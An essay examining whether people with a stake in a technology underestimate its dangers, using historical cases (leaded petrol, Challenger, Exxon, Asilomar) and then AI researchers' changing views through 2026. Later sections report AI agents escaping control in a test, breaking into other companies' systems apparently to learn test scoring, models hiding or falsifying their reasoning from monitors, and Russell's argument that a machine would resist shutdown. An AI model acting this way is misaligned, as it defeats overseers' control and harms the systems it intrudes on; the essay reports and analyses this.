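One ally can make it much easier to disagree with a group. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors on about a third of the trials. When one other person gave the right answer, they went along only about a quarter as often. The task was easy, so participants usually knew the right answer and only needed someone to agree with them. An engineer worried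 about AI also has to decide whether her worries are justified, and an ally may be wrong.

Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think can change what they do. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied young married men in Saudi Arabia, most of whom privately supported letting women work outside the home but underestimated how many other men in their neighbourhood agreed. The researchers told a randomly chosen half the true figure, without giving them any new information about the merits of women's work. Of the men who were told, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others.

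An AI company, or an outside group its employees trust, could do the same by anonymously asking staff how likely they think a catastrophe is and what they think their colleagues would say, then publishing both averages. Employees may doubt that the survey is anonymous, especially if their employer runs it. A list experiment would protect them better, but it is imprecise. With 500 people in each half, the estimated share who hold the sensitive opinion could easily be off by 12 percentage points in either direction, so the experiment would detect hidden worry only if it were widespread.

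If the survey found that employees were much more worried than their colleagues supposed, publishing the results would make it easier for them to speak. If employees had judged one another correctly, pluralistic ignorance would not explain their silence. The survey might also find that employees were less worried than their colleagues assumed, and that some had kept quiet about their doubts that AI is dangerous.

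## What happened with earlier technologies

For many earlier technologies, though not yet for AI, we can compare at least roughly what engineers believed about the danger of their work with how dangerous it proved to be. In a few cases, letters, internal reports or testimony also show what people thought in private, when they had far more at stake than the $20 offered in an experiment.

### A remote possibility

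In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard learned that a uranium atom splits when it absorbs a neutron. He saw at once that if the splitting atom released more neutrons, they might split further atoms in a chain reaction, which someone might use to build a bomb. He had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, but he was willing to give up the idea. Weeks earlier he had asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on it because he could not make it work.

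Szilard wanted to keep any such discovery from Germany. He asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to raise this with Enrico Fermi, who had thought of the same possibility. As Szilard later told it, Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

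Szilard and Fermi agreed that a chain reaction was possible. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it. Fermi's rule makes sense for a physicist who doesn't want to announce a result that is probably wrong, but it is a poor rule for deciding whether to take precautions, because an unlikely danger can justify them if the harm would be great enough.

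There is little sign that Fermi's wishes affected his estimate. He disliked Szilard's remedy, and in 1940 he lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping a measurement secret, so solution aversion could have made him readier to call the danger remote. But in January 1939 nobody had yet seen the extra neutrons, so 10% was a reasonable guess, and Fermi set up an experiment to look for them. By March, Fermi, Szilard and a French team had all found them. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, part of a US government history of the atomic bomb, gives the yield as about two neutrons for each one absorbed. Fermi then agreed to delay publication because his colleagues wanted to, and changed his mind only when the French published.

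Officials had a clearer motive for inaction. In June 1940 the chairman of the government's uranium committee told his scientific advisers that he was dissolving their group. He worried that if the government spent half a million dollars on their advice and no chain reaction resulted, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad that some of the advisers were not American citizens. According to Szilard, this stopped the work for six months. Even if the chairman thought a bomb quite likely, he had more to fear from a false alarm than from a delay.

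Almost all of this comes from Szilard, who recorded it about 20 years later, when he knew he had been right. People who now warn about AI like to tell the story. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, includes the exchange about 10%. Physicists must often have said "Nuts!" to a colleague and been right, but people have little reason to retell those conversations.

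### Who had to prove what about lead

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Everyone involved knew that lead was poisonous. Herbert Needleman and David Gee's chapter on leaded petrol in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2013 collection of case studies from the European Environment Agency, takes its title from an ancient remark that lead "makes the mind give way". Midgley had to stop work in early 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey plant that made the additive died, and more than 30 others fell ill. Soon afterwards Midgley washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to show that it was safe.

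The companies could still argue that drivers would be exposed to the additive only in very diluted form, and they paid for much of the research that might have shown otherwise. General Motors hired the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, and the arrangement later gave the company selling the additive a right to approve the results before publication. After the deaths, the US Surgeon General appointed an independent committee. It examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that harm might take longer to appear and urged the government to keep studying the question, but the government did not. For the next four decades, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a doctor whose laboratory depended on money from the additive's makers.

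Kehoe told a conference in 1925 that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone could show that it was actually dangerous. This meant that the petrol stayed on sale until critics proved their case, and they had little money for research. It also made weak evidence of safety look strong. Suppose a study of a few hundred adults over several months would find no harm 95% of the time if leaded petrol were harmless, and 80% of the time if it caused slow damage, mostly to children. Finding no harm would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 in favour of safety, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

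Kehoe found lead in people who had no special contact with leaded petrol and concluded that a certain amount was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical levels for natural ones, and estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, as the United States took lead out of petrol and food cans.

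Kehoe may well have believed what he said. He defended it for decades, and the question was open enough that his wishes could have influenced his judgment. The companies didn't need him to lie, because they had found a scientist who already thought existing levels of lead were normal. For a long time, nobody gave comparable support to a scientist who disagreed.

### One in 100, or one in 100,000

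On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), written for the official inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that a NASA director later gave the agency's earlier estimate as 1 in 10,000, which is still 100 times lower than the engineers' figure.

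The engineers were probably much too optimistic too, not just the managers who had to defend the budget and the schedule. NASA's *Shuttle Risk Progression* used knowledge gained from 30 years of flights to estimate the risk of the early ones. According to the space history website collectSPACE, it put the risk of disaster at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. If that is right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 earlier flights without a disaster.

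Those 24 safe landings may have reassured people more than they should have. They were almost certain to happen if the managers' figure was correct, but they also had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers' figure was correct. So they gave very little reason to prefer the managers' figure.

Feynman suspected that the managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect NASA's funding. But he allowed that they might have "sincerely believed" their figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers (quoted on the blog Laboratorium, 2003). Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* recounts that he thought they had "fooled themselves" about the O-rings. The designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. When hot gas burned a third of the way through one, officials called this a safety factor of three, since a ring would fail only if it burned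 all the way through.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan came to a similar view in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which draws on interviews and NASA records. She argues that the managers did not knowingly gamble with the astronauts' lives. The first time an O-ring eroded, engineers investigated, judged the damage tolerable and recommended flying again. The next time, they compared the damage with what they had already accepted, not with the original design. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers who later opposed the launch had taken part in many of these decisions. Pressure to keep flying made each decision easier, but nobody had to ignore a clear warning, because each warning looked much like the last.

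The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The forecast was far colder. NASA managers objected, and a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then withdrew its advice. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that NASA normally required the engineers to prove a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove it was unsafe.

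They couldn't do so, partly because everyone focused mainly on the flights in which O-rings had been damaged. One of those launches had taken place at 75°F, so cold did not seem to be the cause. When the official inquiry also counted the flights without damage, it found that rings had been damaged in all four launches at 63°F or below but in only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

### What Exxon's scientists forecast

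Oil companies had an obvious reason to doubt that burning oil would warm the planet. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested all 16 known forecasts of global temperature that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, reported between 1977 and 2003. Twelve of them came from models that the company's scientists had built or run.

Ten of the 16 matched the warming that followed, within the margin of error. Two of the others predicted too much warming and four too little. The forecasts averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as forecasts by universities and governments. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which is 100% for a perfect forecast and zero for one no better than assuming that temperatures would not change. The company's own models averaged 72%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented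 to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

The company emphasised doubt in public. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that there was not yet "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still describing the main causes of climate change as uncertain. The scientists' stake had evidently not stopped them from understanding the problem, and the company's public doubt did not reflect what they believed. The tobacco industry's review articles may have had a similar effect on the public, though many of the people who wrote them could have been sincere.

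The forecasts cannot show what Raymond himself believed. Many of Exxon's managers had received the science in a 1982 briefing that included one of the more accurate forecasts, but a chief executive speaking 18 years later could have persuaded himself that it was wrong. Supran and colleagues are not neutral. They disclose that two of them have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell oil shares. That matters little for the forecasts, which anyone can compare with the temperature record, but it is a reason to treat their claims about the company's motives with more care.

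### Alarms that proved mistaken

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments in their own field. Researchers had just learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different species. The group feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. Berg had already put off such an experiment. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk.

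These biologists stood to lose time, discoveries and perhaps prizes if their work was dangerous, and they raised the alarm anyway. The harms they feared have not appeared in the half-century since. The precautions might partly explain this, but the US government began to relax its rules in 1979, and laboratories have done vast numbers of such experiments under the looser rules. Government scientists also tested one of the fears by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

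Asilomar is a good counterexample to the idea that insiders always play down danger. But the remedy suited them in some ways. The pause was temporary, they wrote the safeguards themselves, and by acting first they improved their chances of avoiding laws written by someone else. Opinions changed when the rules lasted longer than some had hoped. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and later became a fierce critic of the regulations.

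The artificial sweetener saccharin was feared but turned out to be harmless. In 1977, after experiments showed that it caused bladder cancer in rats, the United States required a warning label on foods that contained it. Manufacturers protested that the rat studies did not apply to people. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, another chapter of the European Environment Agency's collection, that scientists now generally agree saccharin does not have this effect in humans, and that nobody could have known this in 1977. The manufacturers had an obvious motive for dismissing the evidence, but they were right. Industry toxicologists who trusted animal tests only until the tests showed harm, like those in the surveys described earlier, would also have been right about saccharin.

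A false alarm can also do serious harm. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an American army base, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The government's experts backed him unanimously, although several felt that he had already made up his mind. No epidemic came, but about 40 million people had the vaccine before officials halted the programme because of a rare nerve disease. By mid-December, 107 cases of the disease had been reported, including six deaths, and it was several times more common among vaccinated people.

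### Counting the false alarms

The people who looked only at flights with damaged O-rings could not see what cold weather did. Anyone who looks only at disasters will have the same trouble seeing how often dismissing a warning is a mistake. Suppose that people with a stake in various technologies hear 100 warnings, 20 of them about real dangers, and dismiss 90% of the true warnings and 90% of the false ones. They will wrongly dismiss 18 and rightly dismiss 72, so 80% of their dismissals will be right, though only because most of the warnings are false. A historian of disasters will find only the 18, and may conclude that insiders who dismiss warnings are always wrong.

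Bayesian Investor (2018), reviewing a book by Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy about ignored warnings, complained that it says little about how to recognise the warnings worth heeding. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies, published in 2001, had the same problem because every case involved a failure to act on an early warning. The editors had invited industry representatives to suggest cases in which precautions had proved unnecessary, but said they received no suitable examples.

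Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for cases that somebody had called a false alarm and found 88. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met this test, and the others fell into five groups.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
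| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Remedy that carried risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were saccharin, swine flu, food irradiation (which regulators were slow to allow), and a crop disease that did much less damage than officials expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that people ignored.

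Hansen and Tickner's evidence doesn't support that comparison. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of sources, several written by critics of regulation. The list shows that those critics often called something a false alarm without good grounds. It can't show how common false alarms are, because it samples accusations of false alarm rather than alarms themselves. They also didn't collect a matching sample of ignored dangers.

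The definition also lowers the count of false alarms. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in any ordinary sense, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. The standard of proof matters too, since scientists can rarely be confident that something does no harm at all. If every uncertain case and every unregulated alarm turned out to be false, the total would rise from four to 47, more than half the list. That is surely too many, but the count depends heavily on how a reviewer classifies the doubtful cases.

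Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that an earlier version of the review labelled many very uncertain risks as real, for example by treating a statistical association as proof of cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as fact. A review that did this would find few false alarms even if there were many. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stand by their main finding.

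The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better sample. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, an account in the magazine Resources of his book of the same name, he took 31 health alarms from an earlier researcher's list, published in 1977, of public controversies between 1948 and 1971. That researcher had chosen them because they were controversial, often before anyone knew how they would turn out. With decades of later evidence, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, so about 42% were false. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from government agents or campaigners. How much sources or journalists had hyped a warning made no difference to whether it was right.

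With only thirty-one cases, the true share could easily be anywhere from a quarter to three-fifths. The list also leaves out warnings that never became controversial. Even with hindsight, careful judges disagree about which alarms were false. Hansen and Tickner say Mazur considered the alarms about mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate false, but they class both as real risks.

### How often people with a stake get it wrong

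Neither review was designed to measure what people with a stake believed, so neither can show how often they underestimate a danger. The famous cases show that such people can be badly wrong. If NASA's later study is right, the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was about 10,000 times too low. But these cases can't show how common such errors are, or whether people with a stake make them more often than others do.

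These cases suggest that a company's public reassurance is weak evidence that its product is safe. The makers of leaded petrol and the makers of saccharin both said their product was safe, and only the saccharin makers were right. Companies' private estimates are more informative, but most of the ones we know about came to light because something went wrong. Journalists and lawyers went looking for Exxon's forecasts, for example, because the climate had warmed. They rarely seek out the files of a company whose product turned out to be harmless, so we don't know what its experts privately thought about the risk.

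To measure the bias, researchers would need private estimates of danger made before anyone knew the outcome, for harmless products as well as dangerous ones. When a company applies to sell a new kind of product, a regulator could ask its engineers and managers to write down separately how likely the product is to cause serious harm. The regulator could ask outside experts with the same test results to do the same, then seal all the answers for 20 years. If people with a stake tend to underestimate danger, their estimates should on average be lower than the outsiders' and lower than the share of products that caused serious harm.

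## How the AI debate has gone, 1950 to 2026

Nobody yet knows how dangerous AI will be, so we can't compare its builders' estimates with the outcome, as NASA eventually did for the shuttle. But people who set the danger aside usually gave a reason, often a claim about what computers would be able to do or how soon. Some of those claims have since turned out true or false, so we can look at what the people who made them did next.

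In 1950, Alan Turing described a purely wishful reason for denying that machines could think. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* responds to a series of objections to the possibility of thinking machines. One, which he named "heads in the sand", was that such machines would have such terrible effects that we had better hope they are impossible. He wrote that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of us who think about the subject at all. He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, because they value thinking more highly than others do and base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't think the argument substantial enough to refute, and recommended consolation instead.

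Turing offered no evidence that his opponents reasoned like this. Meikle's experiments on computers and chimpanzees were a much later attempt to find some. Turing's paper also gives an explanation of their view that doesn't involve wishful thinking. Someone who has seen thousands of machines, each useful for only one narrow purpose, will naturally conclude that all machines must be like that. In 1950 this was a fair inference from experience, and for decades it was more accurate than Turing's own forecast. He predicted that in about 50 years an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of telling a computer from a human after five minutes. Computers could not meet that standard in 2000, though today's chatbots can.

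### After the hype

Early AI researchers promised a great deal. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program they called the General Problem Solver, based on the idea that a computer could solve any problem if it could search through the possible answers and recognise a good one. In an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun explains that this failed because most interesting problems have far too many possible answers to search. Finding the shortest round trip through ten cities means comparing about 180,000 routes, and with 20 cities the number is about 61 quadrillion. In 1973 a critical review, the Lighthill report, prompted Britain to cut its funding for AI research sharply, and another boom collapsed in the late 1980s.

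Krueger thinks this history is a main reason so few researchers spoke up about the danger. By 2012, he writes, most of them had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had narrowed their ambitions to tasks such as driving a car. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. Krueger already knew the argument that AI systems might seek power and resist being switched off, but he assumed researchers had good reasons not to worry. He treated other people's calm as evidence, as the students in the smoky room did. After ten years in the field, he concluded that many researchers didn't know the arguments.

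This account does not depend on anyone wanting AI to be safe. Researchers who had lived through two collapses had good evidence that human-level AI was hard to build. They had also learned that promising it could lose them money and respect, which gave them a motive mainly for keeping quiet. The habit of not asking how close they were could still do harm later, because they might not notice when they got closer.

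By 2015 deep learning, in which large networks of simulated neurons learn from data, was breaking records in speech and image recognition. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) records what researchers thought. Edward Feigenbaum, a retired Stanford professor, said it was ridiculous to discuss the dangers so early because AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni said that nobody responsible would expect anything remotely like it in the next five to ten years. Others were less sure. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University had felt 25 years earlier that there were gaping holes in what researchers knew, but he no longer did. In a poll by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the median researcher saw an even chance of human-level AI by 2050.

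### Impossible, too soon, or easy to switch off

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, collected the dismissals of AI risk he kept hearing. Some people said superhuman AI was impossible. Others said it was too soon to worry, and Andrew Ng, a prominent researcher, compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell also heard that the worriers didn't understand the technology, that nobody could stop research anyway, and that people could simply switch a dangerous machine off.

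Russell replied that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 50 years, nobody would call it too soon to start work. On the off switch, he argued that a robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from doing that even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. He also liked to tell AI researchers about Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day, was irritated by it, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out walking. Experts have also made the opposite mistake, promising many breakthroughs that never came.

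The reasons on Russell's list don't fit together well. If the machine can't exist, there is no need to argue that we could switch it off. This inconsistency proves little if different people are giving the different reasons. It would be more suspicious if one person adopted a new reason each time an old one failed.

Some of the doubt was honest disagreement. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, replied to Russell that flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence plague discussions of superhuman AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in an extract from *Enlightenment Now* that Popular Science published as *We're told to fear robots*, called climate change and nuclear war real challenges and AI takeover a more dubious one.

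Tobacco companies had delayed regulation by promoting the idea that the science was unsettled. By 2018 there was reason to fear that someone would do the same with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Large companies might profit from building it, they could find plenty of sincere sceptics to promote, whether or not the sceptics were right, and uncertainty about an unprecedented technology could last a long time. But there was little sign of a campaign. Sceptics weren't buying advertisements, and of 45 projects then trying to build general AI, only two dismissed concerns about the risks. Some academics may have played down superintelligence for a different reason, because they wanted to protect their field's reputation and funding from another cycle of hype and collapse.

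### Bengio and Hinton change their minds

In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, describes how he set the danger aside. In 2019 he read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published. He writes that he understood the argument intellectually but had not digested what it meant emotionally for him and his career. He kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

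He also had reasons. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected AI to bring great benefits long before it became dangerous. Dangerous AI would probably also work quite differently from the systems of the time, so designing safety measures in advance seemed difficult to him.

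When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, reasoned noticeably better, probably without any new principle, just more computing power and more or better data. He had spent two years on a method that might supply some of what was still missing. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. He read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make such a system controllable.

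Bengio thinks the delay was partly psychological. He writes that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, so they brush aside the thought that it may be destructive, or look for comfort in reassuring arguments. On some days he wishes he still could. He warns that biases probably still affect his own thinking, and asks people on both sides to examine the feelings behind their certainty.

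Geoffrey Hinton, who pioneered deep learning with Bengio and LeCun, resigned from Google in May 2023, at 75, so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes him as saying he had thought human-level AI was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". His recollection is about right, since a New Yorker reporter heard him tell Bostrom in 2015 that he expected it "no sooner than 2070".

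The 2015 conversation also shows that Hinton acknowledged the danger. He said that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, and that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". According to The Millennial Source's *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the “Godfather of AI,” leave Google?* (2023), in 2023 he was consoling himself with what he called the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. His love of the work seems to have affected what he did about the danger more than what he believed about it.

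In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton calls himself a latecomer to worrying about the risks and says he changed his mind because he had recently concluded that digital minds might already be as good as ours. If 10,000 copies of one network each train on different data, every copy can share what it learns by sending the others the changes to make to their connection strengths. People have to explain what they learn in words, and Bengio cites an estimate that speech carries only 39 bits per second.

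### How much to trust these accounts

It is hard to tell what caused these changes of mind because the evidence and the motives shifted together. In the spring of 2023, AI had just improved dramatically, Hinton was giving up his job, and well-known researchers were signing public warnings, which made it less embarrassing to worry. Either the new evidence or the weaker motives to deny the danger could explain why people changed their minds.

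The evidence probably mattered more in Bengio's case. His career and self-respect still depended on his work being good for the world, which may have delayed his change of mind but did not prevent it.

Bengio's explanation of the delay deserves more caution. Someone who now finds a danger obvious may have trouble remembering why his old reasons convinced him, and may conclude that he had been avoiding the truth. If Bengio thought human-level AI was a century away, he was right to work on other things. But the low end of his range was decades, and the asteroid in Russell's analogy was also decades away. Bengio's beliefs in 2019 justified some inattention to the danger, though perhaps not as much as he allowed himself.

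People whose motives and evidence did not change together are more informative. Feigenbaum had already retired when he said AI was eons away, so he had no salary to protect, though he did have a reputation and a life's work. Bengio became worried while continuing his career. Neither case suggests that income decides what people think. But these are famous people whom journalists chose to interview, and researchers who quietly ignored the danger would not have written essays about doing so.

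### LeCun's case

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Bengio and Hinton. He saw the same chatbots they did and did not change his mind. But he told Manyika there was "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. While he still worked at Meta, he thought this was at least a decade away, according to Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns*. A decade is not long, so there must be another reason he is calm about AI.

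In 2019 Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In their view, intelligence helps an animal reach its goals but does not supply them. Our ancestors sought dominance because it helped them reproduce. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador concluded that because AI did not evolve by natural selection, it does not need a survival instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

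LeCun also thinks that large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, will never reach human-level intelligence. A language model learns to predict the next word, and it can give every possible word a probability because there are only so many. The possible next frames of a video are too numerous to list. People get round this by ignoring most of the detail. An engineer, for example, can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature without following its molecules. LeCun wants machines to learn such abstractions for themselves and use them to predict the results of possible actions, so that they can plan. He calls this a world model. He says language models, by contrast, need training for every kind of question and can fail absurdly on an unusual one.

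On this view, AI still needs several conceptual breakthroughs, and no small team working in secret will make them all, so progress will be gradual enough for people to keep up. LeCun expects scientists to direct AI systems as professors direct doctoral students, including students smarter than themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 most academics in the field appeared to share his doubt that larger language models would be enough.

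Russell's coffee robot is the obvious problem for the argument about goals, because it resists being switched off even though it has no survival instinct. LeCun could answer that people would notice this and correct the goal, so the dispute is about how reliably they would do so. Professors also have advantages over their students, such as control of funding and degrees, that people may not have over AI.

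The argument about language models has faced a further challenge. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859. LeCun had allowed for something like this, telling Manyika that proofs and programs are special because a computer can check them. In Seoul in October, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (Park, 2026), he said that current AI merely reproduces human knowledge except in mathematics and software development. But those are the main skills involved in building AI. If machines excel at them, they might help find the breakthroughs he says are missing, and find them quickly.

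LeCun has a stake too. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, according to Brown University (2026), so he gains if investors decide that language models are a dead end. He would also lose from rules that slowed all AI development. However, he was making the argument about dominance years before he founded AMI Labs, so he didn't invent it to suit the company. His consistency doesn't rule out bias, because Meta, his employer at the time, also had an interest in people thinking AI was safe.

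### Money, a break-in and a leak

By 2025 the industry was spending heavily on American politics. In August of that year a group called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict rules for AI. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group.

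Leading the Future's strategy differed somewhat from the tobacco industry's. The group argued mainly that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down and help China, which could be true no matter how dangerous AI is. Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI with Brockman, had signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People can pay to defeat a rule while believing in the danger it addresses, so the spending shows that the donors dislike the proposed rules, but not that this dislike has changed how dangerous they think AI is.

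In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the company's control during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that coordinated on message boards they had set up without permission. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own agents had broken into other companies' systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the OpenAI case, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

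LeCun said in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that such incidents were totally preventable. The agents had done what people asked, he said, but the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, also blamed bad engineering in the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026). He said that chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get.

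They may be right about the cause, but bad engineering at a leading AI company is a reason to worry more. LeCun's confidence depends on people choosing goals well and building sound safeguards. If OpenAI failed to do this in 2026, it or a rival might fail again with a more capable system. LeCun said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. That will work for AI only if the early accidents are small enough to survive and someone enforces safety standards afterwards.

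METR, which investigated the break-in, concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. They showed no sign of a primate's urge to dominate, which fits LeCun's account. But they broke into another company's computers in pursuit of a narrow goal, much as one would expect from Russell's argument.

In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his former colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI's goals in line with people's, put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. (KSL's account, cited earlier, wrongly gives the figure as under 10%.) *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post. Hubinger's estimate is one person's, and people who choose his line of work tend to be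 worried already.

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer thought the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Her sources said that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

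Mills's article shows that some people close to the evidence acknowledge the danger, even though many of them probably have shares at stake. Several told her they feared their executives would choose profits over safety. Her article can't show what the typical employee believes, because the more than two dozen people she spoke to are a tiny fraction of the two companies' staff, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter.

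### Raise the estimate, or change the reason?

When someone's reason for not worrying about AI no longer holds, she can raise her estimate of the danger or find another reason. Suppose that in 2015 a researcher thought human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving within 30 years and, if it arrived, a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Her estimate of the danger over that period was 2%. Progress then persuades her that the chance of arrival is 80%. If nothing else has changed, her estimate of the danger should rise to 16%. To keep it at 2%, she would have to cut the chance of catastrophe if it arrives from 20% to 2.5%, which requires strong new evidence that people can control such machines. If she has no such evidence, she probably settled on the 2% first and looked for reasons afterwards.

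Bengio and Hinton both pass this test. Both had thought human-level AI was far off, and they became much more worried when they stopped believing that. Similarly, before 2012 Krueger didn't expect human-level AI in his lifetime, and by 2023 he was warning about extinction.

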